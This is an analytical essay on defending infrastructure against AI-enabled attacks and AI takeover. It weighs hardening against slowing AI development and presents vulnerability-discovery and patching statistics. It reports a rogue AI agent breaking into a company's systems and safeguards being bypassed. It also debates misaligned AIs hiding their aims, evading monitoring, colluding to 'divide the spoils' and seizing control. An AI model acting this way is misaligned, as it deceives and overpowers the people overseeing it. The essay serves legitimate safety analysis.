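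The lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. If closed models keep improving, criminals will still get a better model every year, even with a steady lag of six months. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could break into six recent releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The buffer could be shorter than the lag if an attacker steals a closed model or gets around its safeguards, or longer if defenders acted on a forecast.

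### What the first buffer bought

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and initially gave it only to selected defenders, the clearest example of a deliberate head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that malicious actors had access to similarly capable models. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

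Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and "similarly" slightly overstates GLM-5.3's abilities, given its weaker results at building exploits. But even if the buffer was some months longer than Anthropic says, it was short compared with the work required. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic said securing critical infrastructure may take years. Finding 10,000 flaws also leaves the work of fixing them.

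Attackers have started to use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. In October 2026 there was a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet. He may be right, but responders would also be overstretched if the system were starting to fail. So far the evidence fits a society that is coping under strain, which is about what this position predicts, though the strongest open models had been out for only a few months.

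### When the dangerous AI is the leading one

The position is weakest against a misaligned AI at the leading developer. Toner says her argument isn't about AI takeover. People have a lot of experience with criminals getting new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adapting over time would work against such machines.

Defenders get a buffer only if whoever gets the capability first is at least fairly trustworthy. Criminals then have to wait for it to spread, and defenders can use the best models in the meantime. If the leading model is itself the attacker, it already has the capability, so there is no buffer. Defenders relying on open-weight models would have tools several months behind the AI they were fighting, and they couldn't trust the best tool for finding their flaws.

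Baptista and Chen reported a small example for Reuters in 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. Hacking ability takes months to reach open models, but that delay gave Hugging Face no warning because the agent came from a leading developer. The company was still able to use GLM-5.2 in its defence, even though that model trails the leading ones.

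Bernardi and colleagues discuss losing control to AI mainly as a gradual process in which institutions let AI make more and more decisions because it seems to make better ones. They suggest limiting automation, requiring human approval for important decisions, and removing harmful AI systems from powerful roles. These measures could help while people can still see what is happening and reverse it, but they would help much less against an AI that hides its aims until it is ready to act.

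Defenses that a utility built against criminals would still be in place if a misaligned AI attacked. They would help most if the AI weren't much more capable than the attackers the utility had prepared for, which is less likely if AI progresses quickly. Toner says she doesn't much like humanity's chances if several new kinds of misuse, economic and political upheaval, and a possible loss of control all arrive within a few years. In that case, the utility would still be preparing for one generation of attackers when the next was already attacking.

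## The case for reducing the hazard first

If utilities can only prepare for the kinds of attacker they have already seen, it might be better to prevent anyone from building more capable ones. Kokotajlo (2025) makes this case in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a copy of Buterin's essay that he posted on the forum LessWrong with his own comments. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario that Buterin was criticising. Several other people who think about AI risk disagreed with him in the replies.

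Kokotajlo thought he might reject only one of the policies listed at the end of Buterin's essay, the preference for protecting potential victims over pursuing attackers. He would also rather protect victims, but he thinks people often don't have that choice. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to put everyone in body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time have good aims, though it may be tolerable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

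But police can catch murderers because the police are stronger, and nobody could arrest a misaligned AI that was stronger than everyone else. This difference limits the comparison but supports his conclusion, since people would have to get such an AI's aims right before it became that strong, or not build it.

### A route nobody closed

Buterin considers the AI's weapons separately (biology, hacking, persuasion) and argues that none of them guarantees victory. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of. Similarly, a beginner who has studied a chess grandmaster's favourite openings can still expect to lose to him, without being able to say how.

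Even if the utility fixes its login page, the AI might persuade the pump supplier's technician to plug in an infected laptop, or ignore the computers and contaminate the reservoir. It could also combine methods. Viliam, another commenter, imagined it releasing a virus, poisoning the drinking water and turning household appliances into weapons all at once, with drones to kill the survivors. The defenders would have to stop every combination, because the AI needs only one that works.

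Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer this fatalism by treating a superintelligence as an attacker that is "extraordinarily capable but still bounded". If they are right, defenders may not need to guess the attacker's plan, because many plans share a step. An airborne germ has to reach people's lungs, so an air filter could help even against a germ that nobody has imagined. But this only works for steps that an attacker can't avoid, and defenders could easily be wrong about which those are.

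Demski's argument applies beyond infrastructure, since an AI that can get round any defence could presumably get round its developers' monitoring too. The argument is a good reason not to create a misaligned superintelligence, but it doesn't settle whether the next million dollars should go to monitoring or to securing water plants.

Gavin Runeblade suspected that arguments about how an AI would attack are really arguments about how much smarter than people it would be. That seems right. If the AI were only somewhat better than the best human hackers, closing the routes those hackers would use could leave it with much worse options.

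### Surviving the first strike but losing the war

Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than *AI 2027*, which its writers simplified partly to keep it short. He could imagine a long war instead of a sudden bioweapon attack. He also agreed that Buterin's defences could prevent a sudden total defeat if their preconditions held.

He doesn't think they would stop the AI from winning eventually. By this point in the story, the AI commands a huge force of robots and drones from factories in both the United States and China. Even if France had networks and a power grid that a superintelligence couldn't hack, and so kept its electricity during an invasion, it would still have to defeat that force.

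Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Buterin had tried to address this by requiring that no single AI control all physical security. A government could, for instance, buy AI from several companies for different parts of its military. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this, but predicted that it wouldn't, because it would lose time in its race with China, its officials would already have decided the AI was safe, and the AI would be superhumanly good at lobbying them.

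### An AI that people already trust

In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain wrongly thinks it has solved the alignment problem. People hand its AI factories and weapons, so it doesn't need to seize them. Kokotajlo thinks humanity's position is already "pretty grim" once the first superintelligence is secretly misaligned and trusted by its company and the US government.

An AI that a utility has let into its systems is a more serious problem for hardening than an unusually clever hacker. Access limits and manual operation could still restrain the AI, but people who trust it have good reasons to drop these measures, since each one costs money or slows the work.

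Buterin wants everyone to be defended by an AI adviser that is loyal to them, but in AI 2027 nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AIs built by OpenBrain's Chinese rival might compete with OpenBrain's, but the rival raced just as hard and its AIs are misaligned too. American leaders wouldn't trust them anyway. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies buying, partnering with or crushing the rest during 2028. He says a world that has cured cancer still can't defend itself because the same AIs develop nearly all the new technology and might sabotage whatever threatened their plans.

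It is disputed whether governments would trust an AI that quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people adopt AI slowly, sometimes over decades, where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* focuses on the most aggressive adopters instead of the most careful ones. The three that matter most to the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. By 2025, 51 percent of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, over a year earlier than in the scenario.

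Using a chatbot is very different from giving it command of an army, so these figures support the argument only weakly. A water utility is probably more like a hospital than an AI company in how cautious it is. But its caution wouldn't help much if the government had already given an AI command of the army.

People can also lose trust in an AI. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's writers, thought it mattered more whether people could work out how to test an AI's alignment by 2028 than whether they could build an aligned one. The AIs would have to keep people from finding such a test, which could be a serious constraint on AIs that were only somewhat superhuman. Governments can also change their minds quickly. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo was encouraged that the Trump administration had gone from opposing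 AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model. However, officials were worried that people could get round the model's safeguards. They had no reason to think the model was deceiving them, and an AI that hid its aims well would not give them a reason to think so.

### How much a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough against any particular attack, but he fears that it would arrive too late. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for the defenders to overcome during an intelligence explosion, when AIs do the research that produces better AIs. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout.

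Even then, at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. So the company with the aligned AI would be the most likely to fall too far behind to compete.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research group Forethought, disagreed. Rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and he thinks an AI takeover would too, so a delay of six months "seems fine". He took Buterin's argument as a reason both to be happier about a world where only one company solves alignment and not to merge all the companies into a single project.

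Davidson's reply is more persuasive for threats that require factories than for those that require only software. A defender six months behind could still install air filters before the leader had built an army, but an attack on a thousand utilities that share a login page might take an afternoon. The leading companies were fairly close in capability at the time. StanislavKrym noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had released, within three months of each other, models that could begin to tackle the same difficult reasoning test. But that was before any intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo worries that the gaps would matter much more during one.

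### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate

Buterin's hopes depend on the second-strongest AI opposing the strongest. Finnveden thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Having more AI companies might not help. Demski argued that even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

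A commenter called GideonF wasn't convinced, arguing that three AIs dividing the world equally would each get only a third, so humanity could offer one of them 80 percent of all future resources to help defeat the other two. Thane Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. Ruthenis also argued that people couldn't rely on tools the AI supplied for checking its promises, because even a mathematical proof might exploit a bug in the program that verified it.

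Davidson thought people had some advantages as negotiators. A single AI that sided with them could inform on all the others. People also have courts and contracts that they want to preserve, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust each other's promises, since successful revolutionaries often turn on one another. And if an AI valued extra resources less the more it had, it might settle for far less than 80 percent.

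Finnveden favoured offering deals but didn't expect them to be reliable. He thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that people would offer AIs a large share of the future, even if that would keep humanity safe. AIs planning a takeover might not need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power afterwards. Once AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which of two AIs was right when each accused the other. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be good at making deals while humanity might not, but noted that a few people could make a credible offer without everyone else's agreement.

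They were all reasoning without examples, and the answer may depend on how capable the AIs are. An AI that informs on other AIs is much more useful while people can still check what it tells them. If the AIs did cooperate with each other, Buterin's defenders would have no superintelligence to install their sensors and filters, and would have to rely on whatever they had already built.

### Building defences before the first disaster

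Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, doubts that people would build many defences. He hadn't read Buterin's essay when he commented, and was responding to a more general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. If so, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it first? He added that even Covid-19 didn't lead governments to shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences.

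One missing product is weak evidence, and there are counterexamples, such as the head start Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview. But starting late would be harmful. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, its researchers commonly find that people must develop the tools and plans for an AI crisis long before it arrives.

The Covid example also counts against reducing the hazard first, since governments also failed to stop dangerous research, which would have reduced the hazard. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about a similar pattern in the roughly 100 war games his group has run. Countries fairly often agree to a global AI shutdown, but usually after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. If people tend to act only after a disaster, both hardening and hazard reduction are likely to come too late.

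### Why Barten wants to try anyway

In his commentary on RAND's safeguards, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, Otto Barten says he thinks most of them are too fragile. The Stuxnet worm has already reached computers kept off the network. An AI could get past shielding and encryption by manipulating someone with access, and limits on how much data can leave a system may not help, because an attacker may not need much. He is more impressed by safeguards that would require an AI to persuade several people, though he isn't sure they would reduce its chances of success as much as RAND's researchers hope.

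Barten's larger objection is that too many things need protecting. He imagines an AI that kills 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. To prevent that, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power stations, and self-driving cars, which an attacker could use as weapons. RAND's approach also involves repeated security reviews, which could take years, and AI might improve too fast for that.

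Hardening today's world would not help against an AI that invented a weapon as new as the atomic bomb once was, or steered a large object from space towards Earth. Barten compares that situation to medieval knights facing nuclear weapons, where restricting access to horses and swords would be pointless. He thinks such a scenario is possible but far from guaranteed.

Barten still wants people to try hardening infrastructure, because success would protect against everyone's AI, including one belonging to a rogue state or to a company trying to seize power. He says he would become noticeably more optimistic if serious policymakers gave fewer people access to dangerous weapons and vital controls, and required more of those people to agree before anyone could use them, but so far he sees little sign of this.

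### Kokotajlo's alternative

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, there is more room to develop and install defences. He also shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI and trusting that its makers have aligned it.

But he believes that attackers generally have the advantage in AI, so he doesn't want to rely on a balance between rival AIs. He wants countries to govern the development of advanced AI together. He admits that this would be a dominant power of a sort, but only in the way the UN Security Council is. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the comparison was discouraging, because the United States and China can each veto anything the Council proposes.

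A year later Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a detailed plan, *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban rapid intelligence explosions, make AI companies publish their research, and let other companies and countries catch up. Each country builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them if it cheats.

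The plan includes hardening, but mainly against misuse rather than loss of control. Of the five problems that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, he ranked loss of control first and misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states last. He thinks well-funded defenders with better AI can mostly handle such attackers, except perhaps when they make bioweapons. He would counter misuse with "basically defensive accelerationism", models that refuse dangerous requests, and a ban on releasing the parameters of the best models. He wants more time to deal with loss of control, because a misaligned AI may hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers can't just fix each failure as it appears. He is sure that a few months wouldn't be enough.

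His group puts the chance of governments adopting something like this plan at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they did, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent. The case for putting prevention first still stands, because he expects the alternatives to go worse. But prevention has a large chance of failing, and any protection would then have to come from defences that people had already built.

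The plan could also make a failure more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson points out that the world would keep building computers while holding back AI software. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take a day or less. A single party that cheated might then gain a decisive lead within a week. In 2025 Davidson thought defenders could cope with a six-month gap, but in this world the robots and factories would already exist.

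He also doubts that countries would carry out the threat to destroy each other's data centres. To punish the United States for cheating, China would have to accept losing its own data centres, and later most of both countries' factories and robots. Davidson leans towards limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly, but he has some sympathy for the plan. He thinks its value depends partly on how bad things would be without it. If an ordinary race were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion anyway, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

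## Whether software flaws run out

Since prevention could fail, it matters how much protection each flaw fixed in advance provides. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* compares software with 6 flaws to software with 6,000. Fixing one flaw removes about a sixth of an attacker's options in the first case but makes no noticeable difference in the second. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, thinks the industry long behaved as though flaws were scarce because its tools found them so slowly.

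The total number of flaws matters, but the value of fixing one also depends on how often independent searchers find the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery. Suppose the water utility's remote-access program has 6,000 flaws and its maker fixes only 50. If a ransom gang would have found the same 50, it now has nothing to use, but if it would have found a different 50, the fixes haven't protected the utility at all.

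Different people do sometimes find the same flaw independently. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software. It went unnoticed for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company each found it within a few days of each other.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Rediscovery also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a program has. Suppose one person finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The second person found a fifth of the flaws the first person found. If the second person's 80 are also about a fifth of all the flaws, the total is about 400. Together the two have found 160, so about 240 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

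The estimate assumes that both people searched the same code, that nobody added or removed flaws in between, and that they can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. It also assumes that the second person was as likely to find the flaws the first had found as any others. This assumption is usually wrong. Easy flaws tend to end up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. If the two people concentrate on different parts of the program, they will find few flaws in common and the estimate will be too high.

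In an experiment reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities in two ways. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed each other's work found 266. Only 12 vulnerabilities were on both lists, which suggests that the projects contain about 466 in total.

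However, roughly half of the group's 266 were outside the core code where the separate agents had to look. Leaving those out cuts the estimate to about 233 for the core code. This estimate covers only flaws that Mythos Preview can recognise, because both searches used that model.

### How often searchers find the same flaw

People were arguing about how often flaws are independently rediscovered long before AI could find many of them. Herr and colleagues describe a 2005 dispute over Eric Rescorla's argument that finding and patching flaws did little good in the long run. Andy Ozment responded by checking Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, and found that the company credited more than one discoverer for just under 8 percent of flaws.

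Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied the question from the attacker's side, using records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, most of which were still publicly unknown. Outsiders found and disclosed less than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities over 90 days, about 5.7 percent over a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, so the ordinary defensive work of that period eliminated exploits quite slowly.

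Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap might be small either because flaws are plentiful or because they are very hard to find. The difference matters for hardening, because an attacker who loses a flaw to a fix can soon replace it if flaws are plentiful, but must do a lot of work to replace it if they are hard to find.

Herr and colleagues found higher rates in public records of more than 2,600 serious flaws. More than one party had reported 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android phones. In an earlier version of the study, the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's automatic testing system had reported some Chrome flaws repeatedly. The revised version counted only reports from different parties.

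The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports of flaws to software makers, and could do so only until a flaw became public. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection of flaws with what the public knew, which is closer to what happens between attackers and defenders.

Software maintainers have noticed many more duplicate bug reports since people began searching for flaws with AI. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while these were still confidential. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Help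 Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). These accounts agree, but they are impressions rather than careful counts.

The likely reason is that copies of a model behave similarly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity makes the overlap estimate less reliable, because the copies find the same flaws even when many others remain. But it helps a defender whose attacker uses the same model, because the defender has probably found whatever the attacker will find. It helps much less against an AI that can find flaws the defenders' models miss, such as a misaligned AI at the leading developer.

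Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found in open-source software can show how often Anthropic found the same flaw twice, but not how often outsiders found the same flaws. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. In November 2026, 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That is 22.5 percent, close to the old figure for Android.

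The duplicate count also depends on when Anthropic marks duplicates. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 2 among 2,736 entries in September, before Anthropic marked many more. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These patches are better evidence than the duplicate count that other people are finding the same flaws, although maintainers sometimes remove a flaw by accident while rewriting code.

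### Searches that dry up and searches that don't

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled how quickly a search runs out of flaws. Their formula for the rate of discovery is R = C × t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching, C is the initial rate and α is how steeply the rate falls. By the tenth week, the rate is a thousandth of the first week's if α is 3, but still about 40 percent of it if α is 0.4.

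The total number of flaws found levels off if α is above 1, but keeps growing for as long as the search continues if α is below 1. Lohn and Jackson put α between 2 and 4 for basic fuzzing, which means feeding a program randomly altered inputs until it crashes, and at about 0.4 for a crowd of people competing for rewards. With their figures, the fuzzer's total would level off at around 40 flaws, while the crowd would find roughly 100 in the first year and over 400 in ten years.

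They concluded that faster searching helps defenders, because a software maker can run a fuzzer until it finds no more flaws before releasing the program. More creative searching might do harm by steadily uncovering new flaws for attackers to use and defenders to patch. They accepted that every program has a finite number of flaws, but people had not yet shown signs of running out of flaws to find.

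The AI models of 2026 look more like the crowd than the fuzzer. Anthropic's group of 45 agents kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which corresponds to an α near zero, though the agents were free to move on to fresh code. Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew from 26,153 in September to 37,966 in November, though the company knew of only 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had confirmed 94 percent of the possible flaws they reviewed. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that the US national database was on course to record about twice as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025. These totals also rise when people search harder, so they don't prove that the supply is endless.

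There are some signs that flaws are running out in well-maintained software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that of the first 34 Stenberg checked, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were confirmed but minor. Any decline seems slow, though, since Stenberg had said in April that people were reporting genuine vulnerabilities in cURL at a higher rate than in 2024, before the flood of AI reports.

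The number of flaws found in a program also depends on the searcher's ability. When Anthropic ran its group experiment with another of its models, Opus 4.8, the agents found 41 vulnerabilities in the 15 projects, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview. A software maker that fixed every flaw Opus 4.8 could find would still leave many for an attacker using the better model. Buterin's long-run prediction assumes that the gap between attackers' and defenders' ability to find flaws stays small.

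This also limits how defenders can act on Lohn and Jackson's warning about creative searching. Attackers can now get creative AI models too, so defenders who refused to use them would only leave the flaws for someone else to find. But the warning is a good reason to search a program before releasing it, when finding a flaw creates no work for the utility.

### Why fixing most flaws may not be enough

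Suppose an attacker knows ten flaws, any one of which would let them into the utility's network. If each flaw independently has a 90 percent chance of having a fix in place, the chance that all ten do is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the attacker has about a 65 percent chance of having a working flaw. If the chance of a fix rises to 99 percent for each flaw, the attacker's chance falls to about 10 percent. But an AI that knows a hundred such flaws would have about a 63 percent chance.

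In practice, patches aren't missed independently, because a utility that has fallen behind will probably be missing many at once. In the extreme case, where each utility has either all ten patches or none, the attacker gets in only 10 percent of the time. That is better for the average utility, but an attacker who doesn't care which town to attack can look for one whose utility has no patches.

Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so it is hard to tell what share defenders have fixed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws itself. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the challenge, describes it as the largest competition of its kind so far.

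For the 2025 final, the organisers hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA reports that the teams found 54 of them (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). These figures combine all seven finalists' results, so they show what a defender could get by running every system rather than any single one. The teams had still improved quickly since the semifinal, when they found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent, according to the organisers' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

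If defenders fixed only 61 percent of flaws, an attacker who knew ten would have at least one left about 99 percent of the time. Today's models would surely do better than those of 2025, but planted flaws may also be easier than real ones. The finalists also found 18 real flaws. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the 6 in C programs.

Layered defences improve the odds a lot. Suppose the attacker has to get through the remote-access program, then the firewall around the control network, and then the controller that caps the chlorine dose. If the attacker knows ten flaws in each layer, and the layers are independent, the chances of getting through multiply:

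| Chance of a fix for each flaw | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

Going from 90 to 99 percent makes the attacker about seven times less likely to succeed with one layer, and about 300 times less likely with three. Patching and layering are therefore worth much more together than separately. Layers also give staff more chances to notice an intruder.

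The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. If all three devices run the same software, one flaw may open all of them, and so may one stolen administrator's password. Ablon and Bogart recommended in 2017 that defenders assume someone has already broken in and design their systems to contain the damage. This advice remains sound even if flaws are practically endless.

### Removing a whole kind of flaw

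Defenders can also prevent some flaws without finding them individually. Suppose a login program sets aside memory for a username of 64 characters. In languages such as C and C++, a careless programmer can let a longer name overwrite the next part of memory, where the program may record whether the password was correct. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can change that record. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, normally stop a program from writing outside the space it has set aside.

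This could remove a large share of flaws. Of the 95 catalogue entries that Anthropic had published by November for flaws its models found, 65 are labelled as memory errors, such as writing outside the allotted space or using memory after releasing it. That share may be higher than in software generally, since many of the projects are written in C and memory errors often cause crashes, which automated searches easily detect.

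Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place. In late 2025 it reported that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent. A utility can't easily copy this approach, because it buys its software from others and may keep a pump controller for decades.

Memory-safe languages also don't prevent errors in a program's logic. One of the critical flaws on Anthropic's list let people bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and gain administrator access. If the utility's login page skips the password check because a programmer wrote the wrong condition, rewriting that condition in Rust will preserve the mistake.

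Formal verification can catch this sort of mistake, because an attempt to prove that nobody gets in without the right password would fail. But a successful proof covers only the stated property. It would still hold if an attacker stole the password, or if a separate password-reset page sent a new one to anybody who asked. It also wouldn't cover a second remote-access program that a technician had installed and forgotten.

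A proof also rests on assumptions about everything around the program, including the processor and the software that translates the code into machine instructions. For example, the utility's program might use digital certificates to check that it is talking to the real pump controller, and the proof might assume that nobody can forge one. Anthropic's models found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that allowed this kind of forgery. With such a flaw, an attacker could impersonate the controller even though the proof was still mathematically correct. Verifying the library as well would help, but it would add further assumptions to check.

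### Whether new code adds flaws faster

Software makers keep changing their code, so they can fix flaws for years without reducing the number that remain. Herr and colleagues noted that companies that pay for reports of flaws might slowly reduce the total, or might only keep pace with the new ones they introduce. AI makes this more uncertain, because it helps people write code as well as check it.

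Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, most of which aren't security flaws. At 10 bugs per thousand lines, a programmer who writes 10,000 lines a year would create 100 bugs. If AI lets the same programmer write ten times as much code with half as many bugs per line, the total rises to 500. To keep the total from rising, the number of bugs per line has to fall by the same factor as the amount of code grows.

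That could happen. According to the same estimates, thorough review cuts the number of bugs by a factor of ten to a hundred, and AI could make it cheap enough to do for every change. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own mistakes. Rising counts of reported flaws don't reveal which effect is larger, because they include both new flaws and old ones only recently found. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* treats the number of flaws, and whether AI will find the subtler ones, as unknown.

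Whether flaws run out probably depends on the kind of software. The maker of a popular browser can afford to have several models check each release. At a water utility, an employee might ask an AI for a small program that graphs the pump readings and connect it to the control network the same afternoon, and no one might ever review it. Because only one utility uses that program, outside researchers are unlikely to look for its flaws, but an AI that had got into the network could search the program for them in minutes.

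## Whether fixes reach critical systems in time

Finding a flaw protects systems only once people confirm the flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, write a patch, and install the patch on every machine that needs it. AI has sped up the search much more than the later steps, so a water utility can remain exposed for months after defenders learn of a flaw.

The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start in April 2026. About 50 organisations used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. It publishes totals for the open-source work on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger, but withholds the details of most findings until maintainers have had time to issue a fix.

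### What happened to 37,966 findings

The table shows the progress of the open-source findings as of 2 November 2026. Most of the counts come from Anthropic. Poireault reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck used the ledger to work out how many entries were unique and valid, and how many had a fix.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 | 100% |
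| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% |
| Checked by an outside security firm | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Unique and valid, by Garrity's count | 5,276 | 13.9% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 629 | 1.7% |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

The last figure is so low partly because Anthropic has told maintainers about fewer than one in seven of the findings. Maintainers have fixed 4.1 percent of the 5,276 unique and valid entries by the ledger's count, and 12.4 percent of what Anthropic reported to them by the dashboard's count.

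The ledger and the dashboard should give closer counts of fixes, because they cover nearly the same flaws. The ledger marks 5,083 as reported or fixed, and the dashboard lists 5,087 as reported. The mismatch already existed in June, when VulnCheck found 27 fixes in the ledger while Anthropic was claiming 88 published advisories. In September, Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger when the dashboard listed 421, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly.

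Part of the gap may come from Anthropic's practice of waiting about 45 days after a flaw is patched before revealing it, so that users have time to install the patch. The delay can't explain the whole gap, because all 421 fixes from September were older than that by November, when the ledger still listed only 217. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably more accurate, but outsiders can't check most of it.

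Other problems bias the figures in different directions. Outside firms have checked only about a sixth of the findings, so many of the rest may not be real flaws. "Valid" in Garrity's count also means little more than that Anthropic hasn't withdrawn the entry or marked it as a duplicate. On the other hand, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the dashboard leaves out all fixes Anthropic's partners made to their own private code.

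### The wait for human reviewers

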